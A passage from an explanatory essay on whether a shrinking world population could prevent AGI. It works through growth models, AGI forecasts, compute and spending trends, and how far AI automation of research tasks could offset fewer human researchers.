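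| 10% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

Population decline could be a real obstacle to AGI if the hazard, h, is 1 percent, but it is almost irrelevant if h is 10 percent, even if the population halves every 35 years. Only the ratio of h to the rate of population decline, η, matters, so doubling h has the same effect as halving η. But h is the larger source of uncertainty, because plausible long-run values of η range from about 0.5 to 2.5 percent, a factor of five, while people's estimates of h differ by far more.

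The formula assumes that a year of one person's research always has the same chance of producing AGI, however much people already know. That may be too optimistic if ideas get harder to find. An alternative is to make the hazard proportional to the growth rate of knowledge, so that each 1 percent gain has the same chance of producing AGI. The 46 years of progress calculated above then replace 1/η, which is 100 years when η is 1 percent. The chance that AGI is never built rises to 63 percent for h = 1 percent, 40 percent for 2 percent, 10 percent for 5 percent and 1 percent for 10 percent. Thirty years of steady effort beforehand lower these figures only a little, to 59, 35, 7 and 0.5 percent.

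This version makes a permanent barrier to AGI considerably more likely, but the hazard still matters most. The chance that AGI is never built varies by a factor of more than 60 across the hazard's range.

### An earlier forecast based on research effort

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used similar reasoning to forecast AGI for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much AI research people were doing and that AGI had not arrived. He then asked what that person should believe about when AGI would arrive.

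Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 percent chance by 2036. But it also implies that the founders of the field should have expected a 50 percent chance of success in their first year. Davidson instead set the first-year chance at 1 in 300, based on how often other ambitious research projects had succeeded, and this lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4 percent.

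A calendar year is a poor unit if the amount of research changes, so Davidson also counted researcher-years. In this version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in all the AI research done so far. He derived this from Jones's idea production function and the assumption that each 1 percent improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. As long as the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, each year contains the same number of trials. He estimated from publication counts that AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year, faster than most fields, which raised the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8 percent. A third version counted increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system and gave 15 percent. After weighing all three and reserving some probability for AGI being impossible, he estimated an overall chance of 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by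 2100.

Davidson didn't consider a shrinking population, but the researcher-year version of his model can be used to estimate its effect. Suppose the number of AI researchers had started to fall by 1 percent a year in 2021. All future AI research would then have amounted to about ten times the research done up to that point, enough for only about 245 more trials. Growth of 11 percent a year would have provided more than that in 24 years. With Davidson's central settings, the chance that AGI would never arrive is about 89 percent.

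The figure is so high because these settings imply that AGI is far away. They start from a low chance of success, and each failed trial lowers it further. Davidson also deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI researchers were to AGI. He warned that such a method isn't useful when the evidence it leaves out is reliable and informative. For example, it wouldn't be useful for predicting the release of the next iPhone if the company had already announced a date.

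In 2021 and 2022, that missing evidence seemed to make AGI less likely in the near term. Davidson calculated that anyone who could rule out AGI before 2025 should lower their probability of AGI by 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent. Epoch AI's guide to his method, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), listed the method's high near-term predictions as a weakness, because the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI.

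Recent evidence suggests the opposite. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 percent, almost twice the previous estimate. Over three years, that is a hazard of about 12 percent a year, compared with about half a percent a year for Davidson's 8 percent by 2036. The two forecasts concern different milestones, and AI could do all AI research before it could do most other work, but that can hardly explain a more than twentyfold difference.

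According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), later forecasting models, including one by Davidson himself, estimate how much computing power AGI would require and include the work AI does on its own development. A forecast that counts only human researchers omits AI's growing share of that work.

### Why the average hazard is misleading

If the hazard is 12 percent a year and the population declines by 1 percent a year, the chance that AGI never arrives is about 1 in 160,000. Nobody should be that confident that AGI will arrive, because the formula assumes we know the hazard.

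Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the hazard is 10 percent a year, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AGI is much harder than it looks and the hazard is only 0.1 percent. The correct method is to calculate the chance that AGI is never built in each case, then average the results. With η = 1 percent, this gives about 9 percent, because a shrinking population would fail to build AGI about nine times out of ten if it is very hard. Averaging the hazards first gives 9 percent a year, and putting that into the formula wrongly reduces the chance that AGI is never built to about 0.01 percent.

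Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that current forecasts are badly wrong. Evidence that AGI might come in 2032 instead of 2029 barely changes the risk, but evidence about whether the current approach to AI can lead to AGI at all could change it a lot. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a blog post about an influential 2020 forecast, reports that most discussion of AGI dates now covers the late 2020s to the 2040s. Much later dates come mainly from people who expect the current approach to fail.

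Even if those people are right, population decline might not be what prevents AGI. Davidson put the probability that AGI is impossible at about 10 percent, and in that case a growing population wouldn't build it either. Population decline makes the difference only if AGI is possible but needs more research than a shrinking world would ever do.

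## Whether AI development would slow along with the rest of the economy

In the growth models, research is a single quantity that shrinks with the population, but building AGI depends mainly on specialist researchers, computing power, electricity and money. These could keep growing for decades while the population falls, because AI still uses only a small part of what the world could devote to it. They can't keep growing at their present rate, but the most likely causes of a slowdown are unrelated to birth rates.

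### A small field can keep hiring

Very few of the world's researchers work on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. If ten companies each have 3,000 people developing such models, which is a rough assumption, the total is 30,000, or about a third of a percent of the 8.8 million scientists UNESCO counted in 2018. Three times as many would still be only about 1 percent.

A field this small can grow even as the world's population shrinks, by hiring people from physics, finance or other kinds of software. Suppose the frontier AI workforce grows by 11 percent a year, Davidson's estimate for AI research as a whole. If the total number of researchers stays constant, a tenth of them will work on frontier AI after 32 years. If the total shrinks by 1 percent a year, the field will reach a tenth in about 30 years, with 650,000 people instead of 880,000. Once its share can't grow any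 further, the field will shrink with the rest of the workforce.

Births affect the supply of researchers only after a long delay. A child born in 2026 is unlikely to do research before about 2050, so nearly everyone who could work on AI in the next two decades is already alive. Frontier AI relies on many people outside AI research, such as chip designers and power engineers, but their industries can also attract workers from elsewhere.

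### Computing power and money

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). It grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that these signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

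Newer chips also run AI models more efficiently than their raw speed suggests. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published in November, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Spending is growing even faster than chip sales. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data centres to draw more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so a lack of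 customers is not yet limiting growth.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) has a model we can use to see how much a shrinking workforce could offset this growth. The model uses the same kind of idea production function as Jones to describe progress in algorithms, which lets AI developers get better results from the same computing power. In one version, research effort combines computing power and researchers. The long-run rate of algorithmic progress is then proportional to a weighted average of the growth rates of those two inputs.

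Suppose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and the number of AI researchers falls by 1 percent a year. If the two have equal weight, algorithms improve only about 1 percent more slowly than they would with a constant number of researchers. Even if researchers have 90 percent of the weight, progress is only about 10 percent slower. The decline in researchers would matter much more if computing power stopped growing.

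### Faster progress in pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

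Some of this acceleration may be OpenAI catching up. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model behind the jump as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The figures fit this explanation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and most of OpenAI's progress then came from later stages of training.

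Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out those later stages. Two broader measures of AI capability show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). So AI as a whole is probably not improving seven times as fast as before. But a company's rate of progress in pretraining can evidently change several-fold within a year because of its computing power and engineering, while the world's population hardly changes.

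### Why growth may slow around 2030

OpenAI and Anthropic together spend roughly $90 billion a year on computing. If this spending kept tripling every year, it would exceed world economic output in about seven years. Its growth must therefore slow soon, whatever happens to the population.

The best current statement of this view is Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe and AI. In its projection, growth in the world's AI computing power falls from 3.4-fold a year historically to about 2.2-fold today and 1.25-fold by 2031. The main bottleneck is the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Shortages of fast memory and chip-packaging capacity also limit production. It still projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031.

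Money for AI development could also run short. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies were spending more. At that pace, a single system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which companies could hardly afford unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stopped growing, computing power would grow only as fast as computing per dollar improved, about 1.4-fold a year. Another 2,000-fold increase, like the one from 2022 to 2028, would then take until about 2050.

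One reply accepted the argument but did not expect progress to slow visibly until 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to make full use of the computers and staff they already have. Another commenter thought chip production would keep expanding after the investment boom and estimated 1.56-fold growth a year. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years instead of 22.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic about this decade, concluding that computing power, investment and electricity supply can all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown. AI development already depends more on investors than it did. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to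 exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further expansion would then depend on savings, borrowing or new shareholders.

A slowdown could delay AI by years. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. They projected that AI able to complete month-long software tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The projected delay was seven years for 80 percent reliability. They assumed that computing power limits research, so AI can't make up for a shortage of computers by doing more of the research.

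Slower growth in computing power might also reduce the benefit of new algorithms, because some help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this effect is real but probably small, based on his guess about how AI companies measure their progress. AI progress could also stall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes an OECD scenario in which AI capabilities stay largely unchanged until 2030, for example because companies run short of computing power or investment falls sharply.

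All these quantities are growing far faster than any plausible rate of population decline. The last column of the table shows how long a population shrinking by 1 percent a year would take to fall by the same factor that each quantity grows by in one year.

| Quantity | Growth in one year | Time for the population to fall by the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times | 153 years |
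| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times | 110 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 92 years |
| Computing per dollar | 1.4 times | 34 years |
| World AI computing power in 2031, as projected by Europe 2031 | 1.25 times | 22 years |

A slowdown around 2030 would make population decline more relevant only by delaying AGI towards the time when the population may be shrinking. But if computing power kept growing 1.25-fold a year from 2031, it would still increase another 260-fold by 2056, the earliest projected date for the population peak.

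### Chip making in a shrinking economy

Once the world economy starts to shrink, AI development may suffer too. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that companies in a growing economy invest in large-scale production, which has high fixed costs but makes each further unit cheap. In a shrinking economy, they would accept a higher cost per unit to avoid those fixed costs. He expects companies to keep patching complex systems at rising expense, or abandon them, instead of eventually rebuilding them as they do today. If a culture of innovation withered in the meantime, an economic recovery might not revive it quickly.

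Hanson also extends Jones's model to an economy with several inputs. Innovation still halts in this version if just one input keeps shrinking exponentially, provided that people invest in the others only as long as those investments earn a normal return. So building more computers would not make up for a shrinking population forever. The result holds only if production can't do without the shrinking input, which would no longer be true of human researchers if AI could do their work.

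Chip making is a good test of Hanson's argument because it depends on very large markets. A manufacturer must pay for research, factories and machines before it sells any chips, and can then make each chip fairly cheaply. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are used to make the most advanced chips.

Jones's model gives an idea of how much the market might shrink. Suppose knowledge grows by 1 percent a year at first, the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, β is 3 and λ is 1. After 50 years the world economy is 21 percent smaller. After a century it is 48 percent smaller, although the average person is 43 percent richer. If chip sales fall in proportion, each chip has to cover almost twice as much of the fixed costs. Even if this doubled the price of computing, it would undo only about two years of improvement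 at the recent pace of 1.4-fold a year.

Population decline is more likely to disrupt the development of new chips than the production of existing ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of chips costs twice as much to develop as the last, and manufacturers can afford it only once their sales have doubled. If people spend a fixed share of their income on chips and income per person grows by 2 percent a year, sales double in 35 years if the population is constant and in 69 years if it shrinks by 1 percent a year. If income per person grows by only 1 percent a year, sales to the shrinking population never double, and manufacturers can never afford to develop the next generation.

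However, the share of income going to AI chips is rising quickly from a low level. OpenAI and Anthropic's spending on computing is less than a tenth of a percent of world output, so it could grow fiftyfold and still be less than 5 percent. Manufacturers could therefore pay for several more generations of chips even if the economy stopped growing.

The supply of chip researchers looks like a weaker constraint than money. If the number of chip researchers fell by 1 percent a year, Jones's formula, with Bloom and colleagues' figures for chip density and a λ of 1, would give a ceiling of about 33,000 times today's density. Physical limits would almost certainly stop progress before chips reached that ceiling. A thousandfold increase in density would take 55 years, compared with 43 if the number of researchers stayed constant.

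A long decline could also destroy existing computing power, because chips, unlike ideas, wear out. If the last advanced chip factory closed, the world would gradually lose its best computers, and to restart production, engineers would have to relearn skills that written records preserve only in part. But an economy half the size of today's would be about as large as the world economy in 2002, which supported an advanced chip industry. However, each new generation of chips cost much less to develop then.

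These losses of scale depend on the size of the whole economy, which can keep growing after the population starts to fall. Economist Writing Every Day notes that Japan's population has been shrinking for 15 years and China's for four, and that total output can still rise if productivity grows faster than employment falls. Both countries can also sell to a world that is still growing, which would not be possible if the whole world were shrinking. Even if the world's population peaks in 2056, as the early projection has it, serious losses of scale in chip making would be unlikely before the twenty-second century.

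### Ageing and public budgets

Pressure on government budgets would come much sooner, because societies age before they shrink. If everyone lived to 85 and worked from 25 to 65, a population of constant size would have 50 retired people for every 100 of working age. A population shrinking by 1 percent a year would have 67. Having fewer children to support would offset the extra pensioners, but governments usually pay for pensions and much of old people's health care, while parents pay much of the cost of raising children.

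A government short of money might cut research grants, universities or subsidies for chip factories. This would affect the leading AI companies less directly, since they rely mostly on private money, but heavy government borrowing could raise their borrowing costs too. *Shrinking without sinking*, an article on the economics of depopulation, points out that the burden of public debt depends on interest rates as well as economic growth, and that interest rates depend on how much an older society saves and spends. If people save more for a long retirement, interest rates might fall, making it easier for AI companies to raise money.

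Japan and much of Europe are already ageing, so this pressure could affect spending on AI in the 2030s and 2040s. The pressure would eventually level off as the age structure stabilised.

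## AI doing research in place of missing people

Two results presented at GovAI's 2020 seminar come from nearly the same equations: explosive growth through fully automated research, and the Empty Planet. Between these extremes, machines do some of the research and people do the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, includes machines in the idea production function, so one can calculate how much of the missing people's work AI would have to do.

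### How much research AI would have to do

Effective research effort, E, equals the population, N, multiplied by research per person, which here counts the machines' work as well.

Knowledge can grow without limit if the total of all future research is infinite, which it is if the amount done each year, E, stays constant. If the population shrinks at rate η, research per person has to rise at rate η to keep E constant. At the fertility rates that the main projections give for 2100, that means a rise of between 0.5 and 1 percent a year.

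Constant effort removes the ceiling, but knowledge still grows more and more slowly. Keeping its growth rate at g requires E^λ to rise as fast as A^β, so E has to grow at

βg/λ

With g at 1 percent, β at 3 and λ at 1, total research must grow by 3 percent a year. Research per person must therefore rise by 3 percent plus η, or 3.5 to 4 percent a year. With β at 2 and λ at 0.75, the requirement is 3.2 to 3.7 percent.

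| Aim | Yearly rise in research per person, η = 0.5% | Yearly rise, η = 1% | Total rise over 50 years, η = 1% | Total rise over a century, η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling on knowledge | 0.5% | 1% | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| Knowledge keeps growing by 1% a year | 3.5% | 4% | 7.4 times | 55 times |

AI well short of AGI could hold research effort constant for a long time as the population shrinks. A chemist who spends a fifth of the working week searching the literature can do 25 percent more of everything else once AI takes over the search. If all researchers gained that much, the gain would offset 22 years of population decline at 1 percent a year, so one such improvement every 22 years would keep effort constant.

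The second aim requires research per person to double every 17 to 20 years. American research effort has grown about that fast since the 1930s, mostly because the country hired more researchers. AI would have to produce a similar increase while the number of people fell. That is much more demanding, but it still doesn't require AGI, since AI could multiply what researchers achieve even if only people could do some tasks.

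Gains from AI count towards either aim only if they exceed the usual improvement in research tools. Researchers have always acquired better tools, including computers and gene sequencers, and Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell despite them. Their estimate of β already reflects that progress, so AI that only continued it would not change the ceiling.

If AI improved research only once, knowledge would still stop growing, but at a higher level. For example, if AI doubled research per person and then stopped improving, a population shrinking by 1 percent a year would eventually reach 1.9 times today's knowledge, compared with 1.6 times without AI.

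Machines that could do research entirely without people would remove the ceiling, even if they did little of it. If they permanently did a tenth as much research as people do today, total research effort would never fall below that level. But someone or something would have to repair and replace the machines, so the rest of the economy could not depend on a shrinking population either.

### Tasks that only people can do

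Research involves choosing a question, reading earlier work, designing an experiment, carrying it out and interpreting the results. Aghion and colleagues assume that none of these tasks can be skipped and that doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. If technicians can run only ten experiments a month, the laboratory learns from only ten a month, even if AI analyses the data instantly. Economists call a task like running the experiments in this example a weak link, because it limits total output however well the other tasks are done.

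The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is 1 or more, an infinite amount of a single task can make output infinite. If it is less than 1, every task is essential. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.3.

Suppose machines become infinitely good at some research tasks, and people do the remaining tasks exactly as before. If r is the share of tasks left to people and σ is the elasticity, then by Jones and Tonetti's formula effort rises by a factor of

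(1/r)^(σ/(1−σ))

If machines take over 95 percent of the tasks, r is 0.05, and with σ at 0.3, research effort is only 3.6 times larger. Effort also remains proportional to the number of people, because the tasks they still do limit the total, so knowledge again has a ceiling. With η at 1 percent, β at 3 and λ at 1, automating these tasks raises that ceiling from about 1.6 to 2.3 times today's knowledge.

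That is a small gain for machines that do nearly everything infinitely well, and the formula probably understates it because it assumes researchers don't change tasks. In Aghion and colleagues' model, people whose tasks are automated move to the tasks that remain. If machines take over 95 percent of the tasks, twenty times as many people can work on each remaining task. The exponent then becomes 1/(1−σ), and effort is 72 times larger.

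| Tasks machines do perfectly | Effort, if people keep to their old tasks | Ceiling on knowledge | Effort, if people move to the remaining tasks | Ceiling on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 1.6 times | 1 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 80% | 2.0 times | 1.9 times | 10 times | 3.1 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 2.3 times | 72 times | 6.0 times |
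| 99% | 7.2 times | 2.8 times | 720 times | 12.9 times |

A statistician can't quickly become a skilled laboratory technician, so the smaller gains are more realistic in the short run. But population decline takes generations, and students can train for whatever work still needs people, so the larger gains seem more realistic over a century or more.

If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, total future progress without AI is capped at the equivalent of 46 years at today's rate. Automating 95 percent of tasks raises the cap to 82 years if researchers keep to their old tasks and 179 years if they switch to others. So if AGI needs 60 years of progress at today's rate, this population would never reach it without AI, but would with 95 percent of tasks automated, even if no researchers switched tasks.

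The ceiling in every row of the table comes from assuming that people always keep some of the work. But if machines could never do some important cognitive task in research, AGI would by definition be impossible, whatever happened to birth rates. Weak links can therefore combine with population decline to prevent AGI only if the tasks left to people are physical, or if machines could learn to do them but researchers run out of ideas before finding out how to automate them.

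### If machines keep taking over more tasks

So far, machines have taken over a fixed set of tasks and then stopped. Aghion and colleagues show that this one-time step raises the level of knowledge but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged if ideas get harder to find. In their model, if machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and research per person keeps rising. It grows at a rate equal to that fraction divided by 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

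With σ at 0.3 and the population shrinking by 1 percent a year, machines would have to take over 0.7 percent of the remaining research tasks each year to keep effort constant. To keep knowledge growing by 1 percent a year, they would have to take over 2.8 percent.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks left to people in American private business fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, or by about 1.7 percent a year. If machines took over research tasks at that pace, research per person would rise by 2.4 percent a year. A population shrinking by 1 percent a year would then face no ceiling on its knowledge, which would eventually grow by about 0.5 percent a year. They estimate a rate of about 4 percent a year in the computer industry, which would be enough for both aims.

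So ordinary automation, at the pace of the past seventy years, might be enough to avoid stagnation. The comparison is loose, since most of the tasks automated in that period had nothing to do with research, and jobs like threshing grain may be much easier to mechanise than designing an experiment. Avoiding stagnation this way also requires machines to keep taking over more tasks forever.

Research also needs enough machines. In the simplest version of Aghion and colleagues' model, people build the machines, which become more numerous but never better. If β is 3, the supply of machines grows too slowly, and machines become the scarce input. A shrinking population would eventually build fewer each year, and the ceiling would return even if machines did all the research. Real machines do improve, however. In the example above, effective machine capacity per dollar would have to improve by about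 2 percent a year, and computing per dollar has recently improved by about 40 percent a year.

If machines did all the research and produced everything the economy needs, the number of people would no longer limit research or production. Growth could then accelerate without any increase in population, and in the mathematics, output becomes infinite in a finite time.

Aghion and colleagues discuss several obstacles that could remain, including that the easy ideas may already be gone. They compare research to fishing, where AI could help the fishermen without adding any fish to the pond. AI could help more if ideas are hard to find because people need so long to learn what is already known, which is how Benjamin Jones explained researchers' rising age. An AI system can take in far more of the literature than a person can, so β might be lower for AI.

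Natural laws also limit some tasks. Aghion and colleagues calculate that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have made only modest gains in efficiency and can't exceed a limit set by thermodynamics. In an appendix, they add an economic obstacle. If each innovation needs a step that machines can do, followed by one that people must do, faster machines bring the next innovation sooner and shorten the time before the current one becomes obsolete. Companies then earn less from each innovation, so they may pay for less human research, and progress could slow or stop.

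### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti built the most detailed model of how weak links would affect growth. In their model, either people or machines can do each task. Machines improve faster than people, and a company gives them a task once they become cheaper than people at it. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation also speeds up research. The new ideas then make machines better at more tasks.

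They first applied the framework to American history. To find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, they asked ChatGPT to list tasks that each industry had always needed and to estimate how much of each task machines did each year. From these estimates they calculated that machines in private business improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If companies had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth since then would not have happened.

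Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how fast tasks passed to machines, a step they call "heroic". If tasks passed to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Their conclusions about the future are therefore uncertain too.

They also calculated what would happen if AI became infinitely good at some kinds of work while everything else stayed the same. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, and an infinite supply of it would raise output by less than 2 percent. If AI became infinitely good at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. These estimates leave out the work that replaced workers could do elsewhere, as do the smaller figures for research effort in the table.

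They consider three possible futures. In one, machines can never do the last 3 percent of tasks. In another, machines eventually do every task. In the third, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. They set β at 3 and λ at 1, as Jones did in his work on population decline, and run the simulation with two speeds of machine improvement.

In the slower case, machines keep improving at the same rate as they have in private business. American growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. The three possibilities are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything and falls to a low rate if they can't.

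At the faster speed, all machines improve like those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In a newer run, from Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

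None of these simulations includes population decline. Jones and Tonetti assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year indefinitely, which would make it about six times as large in 2200 as in 2020. The main demographic projections show the population peaking this century.

How much this matters depends on the strength of the feedback between automation and ideas, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If Φ is below 1, each round of new ideas pays for a smaller round of further ideas, and lasting growth depends on a growing population. When the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, income per person eventually grows at

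Φ/(1−Φ) times the rate of population growth

At the slower speed, Φ is 0.95, so population growth of 1 percent a year eventually leads to income growth of 19 percent a year. If the population grew by 0.5 percent a year, income growth would eventually be 9.5 percent, and with a constant population it would be zero.

If the population shrinks, this formula fails for the same reason as the one for semi-endogenous growth. Replacing β with β(1−Φ) in Jones's formula for the ceiling roughly accounts for the feedback. At the slower speed, this raises the ceiling from 1.6 to 2.5 times today's stock of ideas for a population shrinking by 1 percent a year. So if machines improve only at their historical pace, and the last few tasks become increasingly hard to automate, automation alone doesn't prevent stagnation when the population shrinks.

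This result is less hopeful than the one above, in which steady automation at the historical rate was enough to avoid a ceiling, because the two models differ in what drives automation. Aghion and colleagues assume that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines need new ideas to take over more tasks, so automation slows as ideas become scarce.

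At the faster speed, Φ is 2.06, and each round of ideas produces a larger one. By the same rough calculation, growth would still explode if the population shrank by less than about 3.2 percent a year. The true limit is probably lower because the feedback takes decades to build up, but a decline of 0.5 to 1 percent a year would be well below it.

If 3 percent of tasks always needed people, the ceiling would return at either speed. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth then settles at a low rate because people still get slightly better at their tasks. But they improve only because ideas accumulate, so with a shrinking population even this growth would fade away.

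### Could the weak links disappear sooner?

Some critics think Jones and Tonetti underestimate AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing in their model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago. New ideas in the model improve every task in a fixed pattern, but in practice companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also treats all ideas alike, so it has no separate process by which AI improves AI.

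Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number would depend on investment instead of births. He also thinks AI could change the idea production function, for instance by making earlier discoveries easier to combine, which would lower β. He says he has not built these extensions.

Digital workers would directly weaken the link between population and research, but only for tasks they can do, so adding them doesn't settle whether some tasks will always need people. The point about aiming research at bottlenecks is stronger. Jones himself writes in his slides that weak links earn high returns, which gives companies a good reason to work on them.

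However, even strong incentives can take a long time to produce results. Jones gives two examples. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop after the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, an American race for driverless vehicles. In radiology, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they are paid more, because they do much more than read scans.

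Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that may need people for decades, such as rewiring an old building or calming a patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that economic growth in 2040 will be 30 percent or more. It argues that AI is now general enough to learn physical work, and that robots mainly need ordinary engineering. The evidence is mostly AI's rapid improvement on cognitive tests, so the claim about physical tasks is a guess.

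Bayesian Investor also argues that, whenever robots become able to do general work, other weak links such as energy will still limit growth, but most won't involve human labour. A shortage of electricity can slow research without making it depend on the number of births.

Whether AI takes over most research tasks by 2030 or in the second half of the century matters less for this question than it does for investors and workers, because population decline is slow. Even if the takeover took until 2075, it would come around the time the world's population peaks, or soon after. Research would depend on a shrinking population long enough to limit innovation only if some tasks resisted automation for centuries.

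### What AI already does in research

AI companies publish the most direct evidence of how much research AI can do, and most of it concerns their own work. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

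If AI fully replaced people in 26 percent of the work, and those people spent the time saved on the other 74 percent, research would go about 35 percent faster. The same gain across all research would offset 30 years of population decline at 1 percent a year. The actual gain may be smaller, because AI that leads a project under supervision doesn't fully replace the people on it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

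OpenAI instead measures the share of research tasks that its agents complete without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that this share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. OpenAI's researchers presumably hand over the tasks they expect agents to manage, so 46 percent is not AI's share of all the company's research.

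These uneven results are an example of weak links. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents do about three days' work for each day its human researchers do. If agents' work were a perfect substitute for people's, research effort would be four times as large. But three extra days of checking training runs can't replace a missing day of work that agents do badly, so the gain must be smaller. The agents are also expensive, with the heaviest users spending up to $23,000 a day on them.

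People still do much of the work of deciding what to study. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives this as an example of a weak link. A computer can do enormous calculations in an instant, but someone has to choose the calculation and the hypothesis to test.

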